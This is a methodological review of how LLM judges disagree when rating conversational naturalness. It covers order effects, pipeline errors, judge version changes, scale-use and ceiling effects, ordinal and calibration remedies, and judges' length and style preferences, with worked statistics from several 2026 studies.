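Repeating a call in the same order does not remove a judge's preference for whichever conversation comes first. If a judge has no preference between the guests but picks the first conversation 60% of the time, A wins 60% when it always comes first. A second judge with no order preference gives A 50%, so the team sees a gap between judges that has nothing to do with naturalness. When the team runs both orders, the first judge gives A 60% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

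The judge should see each pair in both orders, because its preferred answer can change when the two are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip. If A wins in both orders, the team records 1, and if A wins in only one, it records 0.5. In that paper, the four judges' internal activations during the first call could help predict which verdicts would flip. Researchers rarely have access to those activations in commercial models, so they have to make the second call.

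Even fairly capable judges change some of their verdicts when the answers are reversed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading comparisons. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, still changed 14.7%.

Some of those changes would have happened without the swap. To estimate how many, the team can call the judge twice in each order. If verdicts change in 5% of same-order repeats and 15% of swaps, order accounts for about ten percentage points of the changes.

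Yagubyan's results show how easily order effects get mixed up with other causes. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A in 21 of the 29 tasks (72%, p = 0.024), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A answers, and GPT-4o the B answers, so the judge may partly have favoured its own model's text, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The main experiment also randomised the order between repeats, so some of the 13.6% may be order effects rather than random variation. If the temperature-zero runs also randomised the order, that could explain why GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one task in those runs.

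### Errors in the pipeline

Even a statistically convincing disagreement can come from a mistake in the code. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a social app in which "digital twins" hold conversations on behalf of their users. One experiment compared four designs for a twin: a rule-based baseline, one with a cognitive module, one with an emotion module and one with both. The first version of the paper reported that two LLM judges ranked the four designs differently. The second version retracts those scores and replaces them with new ones from three judges, who all scored the same 160 conversations, 40 per design. Each score is a single rating from 1 to 10 that covers naturalness, engagement and human-likeness together.

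| Design | Retracted, "Qwen2.5-7B" | Retracted, "Qwen2.5-32B" | New, Qwen2.5-7B | New, Qwen2.5-32B | New, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.9 | 3.8 | 8.56 | 8.19 | 8.00 |
| Cognitive module | 7.2 | 2.8 | 8.54 | 8.22 | 7.95 |
| Emotion module | 7.5 | 5.1 | 8.41 | 8.03 | 7.88 |
| Both modules | 8.2 | 3.9 | 8.44 | 8.07 | 8.00 |

In the retracted scores, the design with both modules beat the emotion module by 0.7 points under one judge and lost by 1.2 under the other. In the new scores, it is ahead by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12. The retracted scores credited to the 7B model came from a simple program that scored length and keywords, not from a language model. Ye and colleagues could not reproduce the 32B scores from their files and do not explain where those scores came from.

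The new scores rule out a reversal as large as the retracted one, at least for these judges, which all belong to the Qwen family. It is less certain that the four designs are equally good. Ye and colleagues call them indistinguishable because the largest gap under any judge, 0.19, is smaller than the standard deviation of the scores within a design (0.29 to 0.58). But that standard deviation measures how much single conversations vary, and the gap should be compared with its own standard error. With 40 conversations per design, treated as independent, that standard error is about 0.06 to 0.13, so a gap of 0.19 is between 1.5 and 2.9 standard errors from zero. It is also the largest of 18 gaps, which makes it weaker evidence of a real difference.

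All three judges put the emotion module last, 0.12 to 0.16 points behind the rule-based twin. The difference could be small but real, or it could be due to chance in the 40 conversations, since all three judges read the same set. An equivalence test with a limit set in advance would have given a clearer answer.

A mislabelled scorer is an extreme case, but routine problems with reading a judge's output can also create a gap. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's responses had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude's. Gemini's explanations sometimes reached the length limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. Requiring the judges to answer in a fixed format with a separate verdict field almost eliminated the failures.

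The way the code handles missing verdicts can change the win rate substantially. Suppose a judge has no preference between the two guests, but 24% of its responses are unreadable and the script records each of those as a win for A. A's win rate is then 0.76 × 50% + 24% = 62%.

Yang and colleagues found a rule like this in their own experiment, in which pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict. If a response in the first round was unreadable, the program recorded "A", and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. But the program had not saved the raw responses or marked which ones were unreadable, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to debate.

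Dropping the unreadable responses is safer, but both judges' gaps must then be computed on the same scenarios. If judge 2 fails mostly on long conversations, its gap will be based mainly on short ones, while judge 1's will cover all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore compare judges only on items where both gave a readable verdict.

Errors can also arise before judging starts. Ayyagari limited the length of answers, which cut off some of the longer ones on Arena-Hard. Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of the model pairs there in opposite orders. Ayyagari warns that some of this disagreement may come from how each judge treats unfinished answers.

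Before interpreting a disagreement, the hotel team can make a few cheap checks:

- Read 20 raw responses from each judge and compare them with the scores in the results file.
- Give the judge guest A's conversations under both labels. The gap should be zero apart from noise.
- Rerun a sample from the saved conversations with the model named in the report, using a fresh script if possible.

The last of these would probably have exposed the Cognibit error, because the real 7B judge scores the twins at about 8.5, with hardly any difference between them.

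### Changing the judge's version

A team may change judges without meaning to, or upgrade on the assumption that a newer model will be a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of upgrade, moving from smaller to larger Qwen3 models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and through four successive releases of MiniMax (M2 to M2.7). The judges mostly compared pairs of answers, and the researchers measured how often each judge matched the reference label, such as a human preference.

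Only two of the 18 tests between neighbouring versions were significant after Holm's correction, both for the step from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar and by a smaller amount on ChatbotArena comparisons. On PandaLM, another set of human comparisons, the largest Qwen3 judge did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%). None of the nine tests between neighbouring MiniMax releases was significant, and the releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise datasets.

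The lack of a significant difference between the MiniMax releases does not show that they are interchangeable. They may still differ in accuracy, and even equally accurate judges can give different verdicts. Two judges that are each right 85% of the time can disagree on up to 30% of the comparisons if they make their mistakes on different items.

Ayyagari's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shows that rankings can change between neighbouring versions of a judge. The two versions ranked ten models on Arena-Hard with a Kendall's tau of 0.78, placing about five of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. Two runs of the same version had an average tau of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so changing the version altered the ranking more than a typical rerun did. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.33 out of 10 with Sonnet 4.5 to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. A team that scored guest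 A with the older version and guest B with the newer one could mistake a drop like that for a naturalness gap.

If the hotel team has to change versions during the study, it should score the same conversations with both versions while the older one is still available, then apply the paired test to the two gaps. Ayyagari had planned a similar comparison for Gemini, but the provider withdrew the older model during that study.

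Yang and colleagues end with a list of what researchers should report about an LLM judge. Applied to a naturalness comparison, it comes to this:

- the number of valid conversations, the number with a readable score or verdict, and how ties count
- the share of readable responses for each judge, and what the code does with the rest
- how often verdicts change when the order is reversed, and how often they change when someone adds meaningless padding to one of the texts
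- the raw responses, with a mark showing whether the code could read each one, and every intermediate verdict if judges discuss or revise their answers
- for several votes, how strongly the judges' errors are correlated as well as how many votes there were
- paired tests, a correction for the number of tests, and confidence intervals where possible

The Cognibit case suggests recording the model name and version that the provider's system returned with each response. Copying them from the settings file is not enough, because that file can name a judge that the code never called.

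## How differences in scale use create or hide a gap

Two judges can measure the same naturalness in every conversation and still produce different gaps. Suppose the naturalness of system A's conversations is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and system B's conversations are 0.5 higher on average. Both judges measure these values without error, but the strict judge labels a conversation natural if its value is above 0.25, while the lenient judge uses a threshold of −1.5.

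| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to system A | 40.1% | 93.3% |
| Yes to system B | 59.9% | 97.7% |
| Gap | 19.7 points | 4.4 points |
| z with 100 conversations per system | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The gap is significant with the strict judge but not with the lenient one. Nearly all of A's conversations pass the lenient judge's threshold, so B has little room to do better. This is a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a team would need about 97 conversations per system with the strict judge and about 340 with the lenient one.

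More conversations would make the lenient judge's gap significant but would not make it any larger. If both judges rate the same 200 conversations, the expected z for the difference between their gaps is 2.2. A paired test would therefore often find a judge-by-system interaction, even though the judges agree completely about how natural each conversation is. (The same arithmetic can make a judge appear to favour its own model family.)

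Scale use can also reverse a gap. Suppose B's conversations also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The strict judge now accepts 57% of B's conversations and 40% of A's, while the lenient judge accepts 91% of B's and 93% of A's. B is better on average but produces more very bad conversations, which are the only ones the lenient judge rejects.

Average scores on a 1–5 scale can mislead in the same way. These scores are ordinal, meaning their order is known but the distances between them are not. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating them as ordinary numbers can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversed effects. They also note that no analysis of the plain averages can reliably detect the problem.

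### How two judges split in CoMPASS

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually well-documented example, although it measures parasocial attachment rather than naturalness. Its benchmark scores how far a chatbot reinforces a user's tendency to treat it as a person, bond with it or depend on it. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. A fifth of the conversations were controls, in which the user did not push for attachment. In the others, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, sought affection, depended on it for decisions, or did all three.

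Claude Sonnet 4 (Judge A) and GPT-5.2 (Judge B) scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals. A score of 0 meant the chatbot maintained a boundary, 1 was neutral, 2 meant mild reinforcement, and 3 meant active reinforcement. The rank correlation between the judges' overall scores was 0.80 across the 800 conversations, above the minimum of 0.6 the team had set in advance.

The team then ran 24 matched contrasts, one for each combination of the eight models and three kinds of pressure. Each contrast compared the conversations under that pressure with the control conversations, using the score designed for that pressure.

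| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average overall score in control conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Significant matched contrasts | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Matched contrasts with a negative effect | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Highest model average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |

The judges differed on significance in 10 contrasts and on the direction of the effect in 7. A difference in significance does not by itself show that two gaps differ, but all 10 contrasts were significant only under Judge A, and with noise alone, some would probably have been significant only under Judge B. The direction results are less certain because the tests were one-sided, checking only for increases, so they can't show which of the negative effects were more than noise.

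The eight models came out in almost the same order under both judges, with one pair of neighbours swapped (rank correlation 0.98).

Singh and colleagues attribute the split to Judge B's tendency not to give 0s. If Judge B's scores were higher by a constant, the difference would cancel in each contrast, as severity does. If Judge B compressed the scale, so that its score was always 0.8 plus half of Judge A's, the effect and the noise would both halve and the significance would not change. An effect loses significance when a judge gives the same score to replies that the other judge separates, as the lenient judge did in the first example.

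The fall from 7.1-fold to 2.4-fold is weaker evidence of compression than it looks, because adding the same amount to every score also lowers the ratio. Under Judge A, the model averages ran from 0.14 to 0.99. Adding 0.6 to both gives 0.74 and 1.59, a ratio of 2.1. The corresponding averages under Judge B were about 0.70 and 1.66, estimated from the average difference between the judges for each model. The distance between the lowest and highest model was therefore 0.85 points under Judge A and about 0.96 under Judge B, so it did not shrink.

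The effect of pressure was smaller under Judge B. Averaged over all models and kinds of pressure, the overall score under Judge A was 0.36 points higher in the pressure conversations than in the control conversations. The published figures imply that the increase under Judge B was at most about 0.06. A judge that only compressed the scale would also have reduced the differences between models.

A more likely explanation is that the judges used the score of 0 differently. If a user asks for help with homework and the chatbot helps, no boundary is at issue. Judge A seems to have scored such replies 0, and Judge B 1 for "neutral". When a user then pressed for affection and the chatbot refused, Judge B could give a 0 for maintaining a boundary, so the score fell under pressure. This fits the results for the two Claude models, which resisted most and showed negative effects for all three kinds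 of pressure under Judge B.

Singh and colleagues suspect a clause in the instructions that told the judges to score routine empathy towards a distressed user as 1 instead of 0 on three of the signals. Judge B may have applied it to all seven. When they limited the clause more tightly, the correlation between the judges fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80 for dependency and from 0.55 to 0.52 for treating the chatbot as a person. This does not rule the clause out, since a correlation can stay the same while a judge starts using 0 more often. They had no human ratings to show which judge's reading was better.

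### Why a high correlation did not help

The correlation of 0.80 between the two judges came largely from differences between the models. Some models resisted attachment and others encouraged it, and both judges could tell them apart. Within a single model, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The within-model average is the relevant figure here because the matched contrasts compare conversations with the same model.

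Correlations fall when the things being rated are similar, even if the judges are no less accurate. Suppose two judges' scores each contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the expected correlation is:

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.80

If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.15, it is:

0.15² / (0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.36

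The CoMPASS results follow this pattern. The average absolute difference between the judges was almost the same for Gemini 3 Flash (0.74) and GPT-5 nano (0.76). But Judge A's scores had a spread of 0.43 for Gemini and 0.18 for GPT-5 nano, and the correlation between the judges was 0.82 for Gemini and 0.17 for GPT-5 nano. A low correlation within one system can therefore mean that its conversations are all alike, and a high correlation across many systems is weak evidence about a comparison between two of them.

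### Looking at the distribution of scores

The easiest check is to plot how often each judge gives each score, separately for each system. If one of the hotel team's judges gives 85% of each guest's conversations a 5, a small gap under that judge is weak evidence that the guests are equally natural.

On MirrorBench's question about whether a user seemed real, two judges answered yes about 97% of the time and the others about 80%. Under the normal model used above, an imitator 0.5 standard deviations better would raise the 80% rate to 91%, but the 97% rate only to 99%. Hathidara and colleagues suggest also asking the question about the real users, which shows how high a judge's score can realistically go.

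Looking only at the ends of the scale can miss scores that cluster elsewhere. CoMPASS's Judge B, for example, gave 61.4% of turns a 1, just above the bottom of its scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* includes a check that both the human and the LLM raters used all five scores on its scale. This catches a judge that never gives a 1 or a 5, but not one that uses every score at least once and still gives the same score nine times out of ten.

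A plot also can't show whether scores cluster because the judge is lenient or because nearly all the conversations are good. Plotting is most useful in a pilot, when the team can still rewrite the score descriptions so that a 5 is harder to earn. Rewriting them after seeing the main results would raise the same problem as choosing a judge after seeing the results.

### Modelling each judge's thresholds

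An ordinal model treats a score as a range of underlying quality. The judge forms an impression on a continuous scale and reports the score whose range contains it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes each threshold as the quality level at which the judge becomes willing to give that score or a higher one. In the normal version, called ordered probit:

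probability of score k or higher = Φ(naturalness − threshold for k)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. In the opening example there is only one threshold, so it takes two steps to recover the underlying gap. The first is to convert each percentage back into a distance from the threshold, and the second is to subtract:

strict judge: 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.50

lenient judge: 2.00 − 1.50 = 0.50

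The judges no longer appear to disagree, but the missing information is still missing. With 100 conversations per system, the 95% interval is about 0.15 to 0.85 for the strict judge and −0.16 to 1.16 for the lenient one. The lenient judge's result is still not significant, but the team can now see that it is an imprecise measurement of the same gap. If a judge's answer is yes for every conversation from both systems, the model can't estimate a gap.

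*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* both use a many-facet Rasch model for ratings. This kind of model gives each judge one severity value and assumes that all judges space their thresholds in the same way. That works if one judge is simply stricter than another, but not if one of them gives the same score across most of the scale.

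*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines several judges' ratings without human labels. It gives each judge its own thresholds and estimates how sharply that judge's scores rise with quality. A rating counts for little where the judge gives almost everything the same score. In the opening example, the lenient judge's answer about one of B's conversations carries about a fifth as much information as the strict judge's.

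Judge-specific thresholds alone did little in Ahn's tests. Compared with a plain average of five judges, they changed the correlation with human ratings by between −0.002 and +0.009. The full method, which also weights judges by their estimated reliability, raised the correlation by 0.013 to 0.025 on Topical-Chat, a set of 360 dialogue responses. The published result averages over the six qualities rated there, only one of which is naturalness. The tests measured how well the method ordered single items, so they don't show how much thresholds help when two judges' scores give different gaps between systems.

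To test whether the judges split only because they use different thresholds, the team should fit the model twice. The first version gives each judge its own thresholds but assumes one underlying gap for all of them. The second also allows a different gap for each judge. If the second fits clearly better, thresholds alone do not explain the split. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies a Rasch model to ratings of hate speech, recommends treating poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

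The model should also let the systems differ in how much their conversations vary. In the example where B's standard deviation was 1.5, a model that assumed equal variation would estimate B's lead at +0.42 from the strict judge and −0.17 from the lenient one. With a single judge, estimating the difference in variation requires a scale with at least three scores, because a lower average and a wider spread can produce the same share of yes answers on a yes-or-no question. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit ordinal models in the statistics program R.

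### Standardising each judge's scores

A simpler remedy is to subtract each judge's average from its scores and divide by that judge's standard deviation. This stops a judge that uses the whole scale from dominating the combined average. Hathidara and colleagues suggest normalising each judge's scores separately, in this or a similar way, before combining them.

Standardising only partly corrects a ceiling effect. In the opening example, the strict judge's gap becomes 0.39 standard deviations and the lenient judge's 0.21, so the strict judge's gap is 1.9 times as large instead of 4.5 times. Each judge's test result stays the same, because dividing all of a judge's scores by one number changes the gap and its standard error by the same factor.

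The standard deviation also depends on factors unrelated to the gap. Noise in a judge's scores increases it, which makes the standardised gap smaller. Adding a very unnatural third system to the study would also increase it and shrink the standardised gap between the other two. The team also needs to standardise both systems' scores together, because standardising each system's scores separately would make both averages zero and remove the gap.

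### Asking for a choice instead of a score

In a pairwise comparison, a judge doesn't need a threshold for "natural". If the judges in the opening example compare a randomly chosen conversation from each system, both prefer B's 64% of the time. With 100 pairs, this gives a z of about 2.8, so the lenient judge detects the gap as well as the strict one.

The team has to collect new verdicts for this to work. If it instead used the existing scores and counted the higher-scoring conversation as the winner, as Ahn does to test a pairwise version of AGORA, 91% of the lenient judge's pairs would be ties and B's win rate would be only 52%.

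Pairwise judges can differ in how readily they call a tie, which Ahn's pairwise model handles by giving each judge its own tie range. Their verdicts are also still subject to family preference and order effects. Katoch and colleagues analysed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and found that an otherwise even comparison would go to the second answer about 54% of the time. The hotel team would also need a few pointwise ratings to see whether either guest sounds natural at all.

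### Anchoring a judge's scores to human ones

Human scores for a small sample, called anchors, can show how a judge's scale relates to a human one. Sunkavalli tested three ways of using them on the Brazilian exam essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1000. The table shows the typical error on other essays, averaged over the judges, after calibration on 100 anchors.

| Calibration | Typical error in points |
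|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add a constant to match the human average | 160 |
| Match the human average and spread | 154 |
| Match each percentile of the human scores | 178 |

Adding a constant brought most of the improvement, and it worked almost as well with 10 anchors (167), but it does not change the gap between two systems. Matching the spread can change the size of a gap but not its significance under that judge. Matching percentiles can correct a scale that the judge compresses in one region, but here it overfitted the 100 anchors and gave a larger error than the two simpler methods.

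Regression to the mean is also easily mistaken for compression. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Regression explains part of this, because essays with very low human scores include some that the human marked too harshly, and a second rater would tend to score those higher even without compressing the scale.

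Sunkavalli therefore repeated the check on four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained human raters. The first rater's scores determined which essays counted as weak or strong, and the judges' scores were then compared with the second rater's. The judges clearly compressed the scale on two sets, but not on a third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. A team that wants to correct for compression in naturalness ratings needs to test for it on its own conversations, ideally with two human ratings of each anchor. The anchors should come from both systems, because the judge's scores may relate to human scores differently for each.

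### MirrorBench's controls

Hathidara and colleagues calibrate judges without collecting human ratings. The judge compares a real conversation with an identical copy in the human-human control, and does the same for a conversation from a simulated user, which they call a "proxy", in the proxy-proxy control. When the judge rates how similar two users are from 0 to 1, both controls should score close to 1. If a judge gives identical conversations only 0.9, then 0.9 is the practical maximum for that judge.

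For the pairwise metric, they also define a calibrated score:

calibrated score = (raw win rate − proxy-proxy) / (human-human − proxy-proxy)

They replace the denominator with 0.000001 if it is smaller than that, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. They interpret 0 as no better than the proxy-proxy baseline and 1 as indistinguishable from a human.

The difficulty is that a judge has no reason to prefer either of two identical conversations. As Hathidara and colleagues note, a comparison of a conversation with itself should give a win rate near 0.5. But that is true of both controls, so the denominator should be near zero. These invented values show what happens:

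| Raw win rate | Proxy-proxy | Human-human | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |

In the first row, the judge can't tell the imitation from a real person, yet the imitation gets 0, the worst possible score. Raising the raw win rate by 0.01 changes the score to 1. In the third row, a small difference between the controls halves the score. Differences of this size arise by chance. If a judge picks at random between identical texts and makes three judgments on each of 195 conversations, the difference between the two controls has a standard error of about 0.03. The calibrated score then mostly depends on whether the raw win rate was above or below 0.5, with some noise close to 0.5.

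This does not affect MirrorBench's main comparisons, which use centred win rates. The controls are still useful for finding errors. If a self-comparison gives 0.6, the code may not be randomising the order properly or may be misreading ties.

A usable scale needs two anchors that the judge can tell apart. Real users provide one, at a win rate of 0.5. A deliberately poor imitator could provide the other:

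rescaled score = (raw win rate − poor imitator's win rate) / (0.5 − poor imitator's win rate)

MirrorBench contains a candidate for the lower anchor. When GPT-4o had to imitate users without a description of them, its win rate on ChatbotArena fell from 0.499 to 0.296 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. With 0.296 as the anchor, a raw win rate of 0.45 becomes 0.75 on a scale from the poor imitator (0) to a real user (1). On ClariQ, a dataset of conversations with clarifying questions, the same change reduced the win rate to 0.000. That is a poor anchor, because when the judge always picks the human, the win rate can't measure how much worse the imitator is.

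Each judge would need its own lower anchor, measured on the same poor imitations. The team should keep scores above 1 as they are, because they show that the judge rated the imitation higher than real people.

This kind of rescaling can't reverse a judge's preference, because it always turns a win rate of 0.5 into 1. It therefore can't explain why some of MirrorBench's judges preferred GPT-4o's imitations to real users and others did not. Differences in severity can't explain this split either, because the judges were choosing between two conversations. Frequent ties could pull a judge's win rate towards 0.5 and hide a preference, but they couldn't push it clearly below 0.5. The share of ties under each judge would show how much of the split ties can explain.

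## How judges reward different features under the name of naturalness

A judge has to combine several qualities into one verdict on naturalness, such as fluency, everyday wording and the length of the messages. If two judges combine them differently, they can disagree even in direct comparisons, as MirrorBench's judges did. Take two simulated users, X and Y, and two judges that give them identical scores for fluency and colloquial style:

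| | Fluency | Colloquial style | Overall, judge 1 (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Overall, judge 2 (weights 0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.44 | 4.08 |
| Y | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.16 | 4.12 |
| Gap (X minus Y) | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.28 | −0.04 |

Judge 1 rates X clearly above Y, and judge 2 rates Y very slightly above X. The ranking reverses when the weight on fluency is 0.625. Each judge is perfectly consistent, but they measure different mixtures of qualities, so neither more data nor a model of their thresholds would reduce their disagreement.

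### Agreeing on the features but not on the winner

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real judges differ in this way. 21 LLM judges picked the better answer in 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, they decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. The main analysis left out two judges with strong order effects and counted only attribute verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

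Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they picked different winners. In one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one answer and 11 preferred the other, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts. Each judge's weights were stable (reliability of at least 0.91 between halves of the data), but the average correlation between judges' weights was only 0.61.

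When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, well below the average of 85.9%, and accuracy was one of the most heavily weighted attributes. Judges can therefore differ both in how they weigh a feature and in how they perceive it. The study covers general preference rather than naturalness, and the regression assumes that judges simply add up the attributes.

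### Three judges and eight people on group chats

In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) asked people and LLMs directly about naturalness. Six models wrote casual conversations between three characters on ten topics, such as hobbies or planning an imaginary heist. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 20 words or fewer and to use fillers and slang where appropriate.

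Eight graduate students and three LLM judges compared pairs of conversations. They chose which one sounded more like "something real people would say in everyday life", which was more engaging, and which group they would rather continue chatting with, which counted as their overall preference. They could also choose a tie. The LLM judges' prompt included an instruction not to be biased by length.

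On overall preference, Cohen's kappa was 0.29 between people and only 0.11 to 0.18 between people and the judges. Between the judges it was 0.68, which could partly reflect shared errors. Even so, the judges gave some models very different win rates:

| Model that wrote the conversations | People | Llama 3.3 judge | Gemini 3 Flash judge | GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
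| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

GPT-OSS won 52% of its comparisons under one judge and 12% under another. Its win rate was 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's under the Llama judge, 28 points lower under GPT-5.2 and 72 points lower under Gemini. People gave the two models the same win rate. A preference for models from the judge's own family may explain part of the Gemini judge's result, but not why the Llama judge put GPT-OSS ahead.

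The human column is not quite comparable with the others. Each judge's win rates add up to 300%, as they should for six models with no ties, but the human win rates add up to only 234%, so human ties seem to count as a win for neither model. If a tie counted as half a win for each model, the human figures would be about 11 points higher on average, and GPT-5.1's would be around 55%, still far below its win rate from any of the judges.

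These win rates are for overall preference. Samanta and colleagues write that naturalness showed similar trends, but naturalness and overall preference differ in one of their printed examples. All three judges preferred GPT-5.1 to Gemma overall, but only the Gemini judge also rated it more natural. The other two rated Gemma more natural, and the human verdict was a tie.

The number of comparisons is also unclear. The paper usually gives 319 but sometimes 150, and it does not explain the difference. The lower number would fit 15 pairs of models on ten topics.

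### Length and assistant style

Samanta and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the judges' tendency to favor long, assistant-like messages. When they regressed each model's win rate on its average message length in tokens (words or pieces of words), length accounted for between 51% and 94% of the variance, depending on the judge.

Each regression has only six points, one per model. The Llama judge ranked the models exactly by message length, from GPT-5.1 (31 tokens per message) to Qwen (18). For the other two judges, the link with length comes mostly from GPT-5.1. Without that model, the published averages give 18% instead of 51% for the Gemini judge and 26% instead of 74% for the GPT-5.2 judge. Those two judges may be rewarding something other than length in GPT-5.1's writing.

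Human win rates also rose with length, but less than a third as steeply. Most of that rise comes from Qwen, which wrote the shortest messages and was the least popular model.

To test the effect of style more directly, the team then replaced one of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1 and had the Gemini and GPT-5.2 judges compare the mixed group with an all-Llama group on each of the ten topics. Both judges chose the mixed group all ten times. Both also chose an all-GPT-5.1 group over the mixed group every time.

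People showed no such pattern. They preferred the mixed group to the Llama group in 37.5% of their judgments and the Llama group in 33.3%, and the rest were ties. When they compared the mixed group with the all-GPT-5.1 group, they preferred each in 38.1% of their judgments.

A result of 10–0 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), although with ten topics the true rate could be as low as about 69%. The human percentages could come from as few as 24 and 21 judgments, which would be too few to rule out a moderate preference. The replacement also changed several things at once, because a GPT-5.1 speaker makes the conversation longer and more assistant-like, and may have more interesting things to say.

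In the last test, the team shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1's conversations, so that replies no longer followed the messages they answered. Both judges still preferred the shuffled conversations to Qwen's intact ones on all ten topics. A shuffled conversation is unlikely to sound more like real people talking than an intact one, so this is strong evidence that the judges were responding to something other than naturalness.

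The order may still have affected the judges' choices, because a judge could penalise the shuffling and still prefer GPT-5.1's writing to Qwen's. Qwen was the least popular model with people too. Comparing each GPT-5.1 conversation with its own shuffled version would show whether the order affects the judges' choices at all.

### Judges that almost never call a tie

People called a tie in about 21% of the comparisons. The Gemini and GPT-5.2 judges never did, and the Llama judge did only once, although they were prompted to consider a tie when the conversations were close in quality.

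Avoiding ties lowers a judge's agreement with people, but not enough to explain the low kappa values here. A judge that never called a tie but matched people on every other comparison would still have a kappa of about 0.65. When people did pick a winner, the judges agreed with them roughly 58% to 62% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

A judge that avoids ties can also create a gap between two evenly matched systems. If people call a tie in 21% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each system has a 50% win rate when ties count as half. A judge that agrees with every human choice but picks the longer conversation whenever people call a tie would give the wordier system a 60.5% win rate. Ties matter most between models of similar quality, and they are also more common there. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median human tie rate of 11.4% across pairs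 of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% among pairs that were close in quality.

LLM judges can also report differences in formality where people see none. In *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a human panel rated 25 of 40 pairs of replies equally formal, while two LLM judges gave that rating to only 3 and 0 pairs. In the 15 pairs where the panel did pick a reply, the judges picked the same one 14 and 12 times, so they could detect a clear difference in formality.

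Some of the extra choices may still be correct. In Landesberg's experiment, the judge often gave ties when it scored answers separately, but it tied on only 3.9% of pairs when it compared them directly. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, its direct choices were right 78.5% of the time. A team with some human ratings can check which system the judge chose in comparisons that people called ties. These choices shift the gap if they mostly favour one system, but only add noise if they split evenly.

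### Speech judges and their listeners

It is easier to change one feature without changing others in speech than in conversation. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges, five of which can compare two clips. Of those five, only SpeechJudge-GRM was built specifically to judge naturalness. The study changed one feature at a time, and 15 listeners rated a smaller set of the same kinds of pairs for naturalness and speech quality together. The table shows how often the judges and the listeners chose the changed clip, with ties counting as half.

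| Change | Average of five judges | Range across judges | SpeechJudge-GRM | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 54.1–61.6% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Richer wording, same meaning | 70.7% | 57.0–84.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 53.1% | 47.0–59.8% | 47.8% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 40.3% | 32.8–55.5% | 39.2% | 21.7% |

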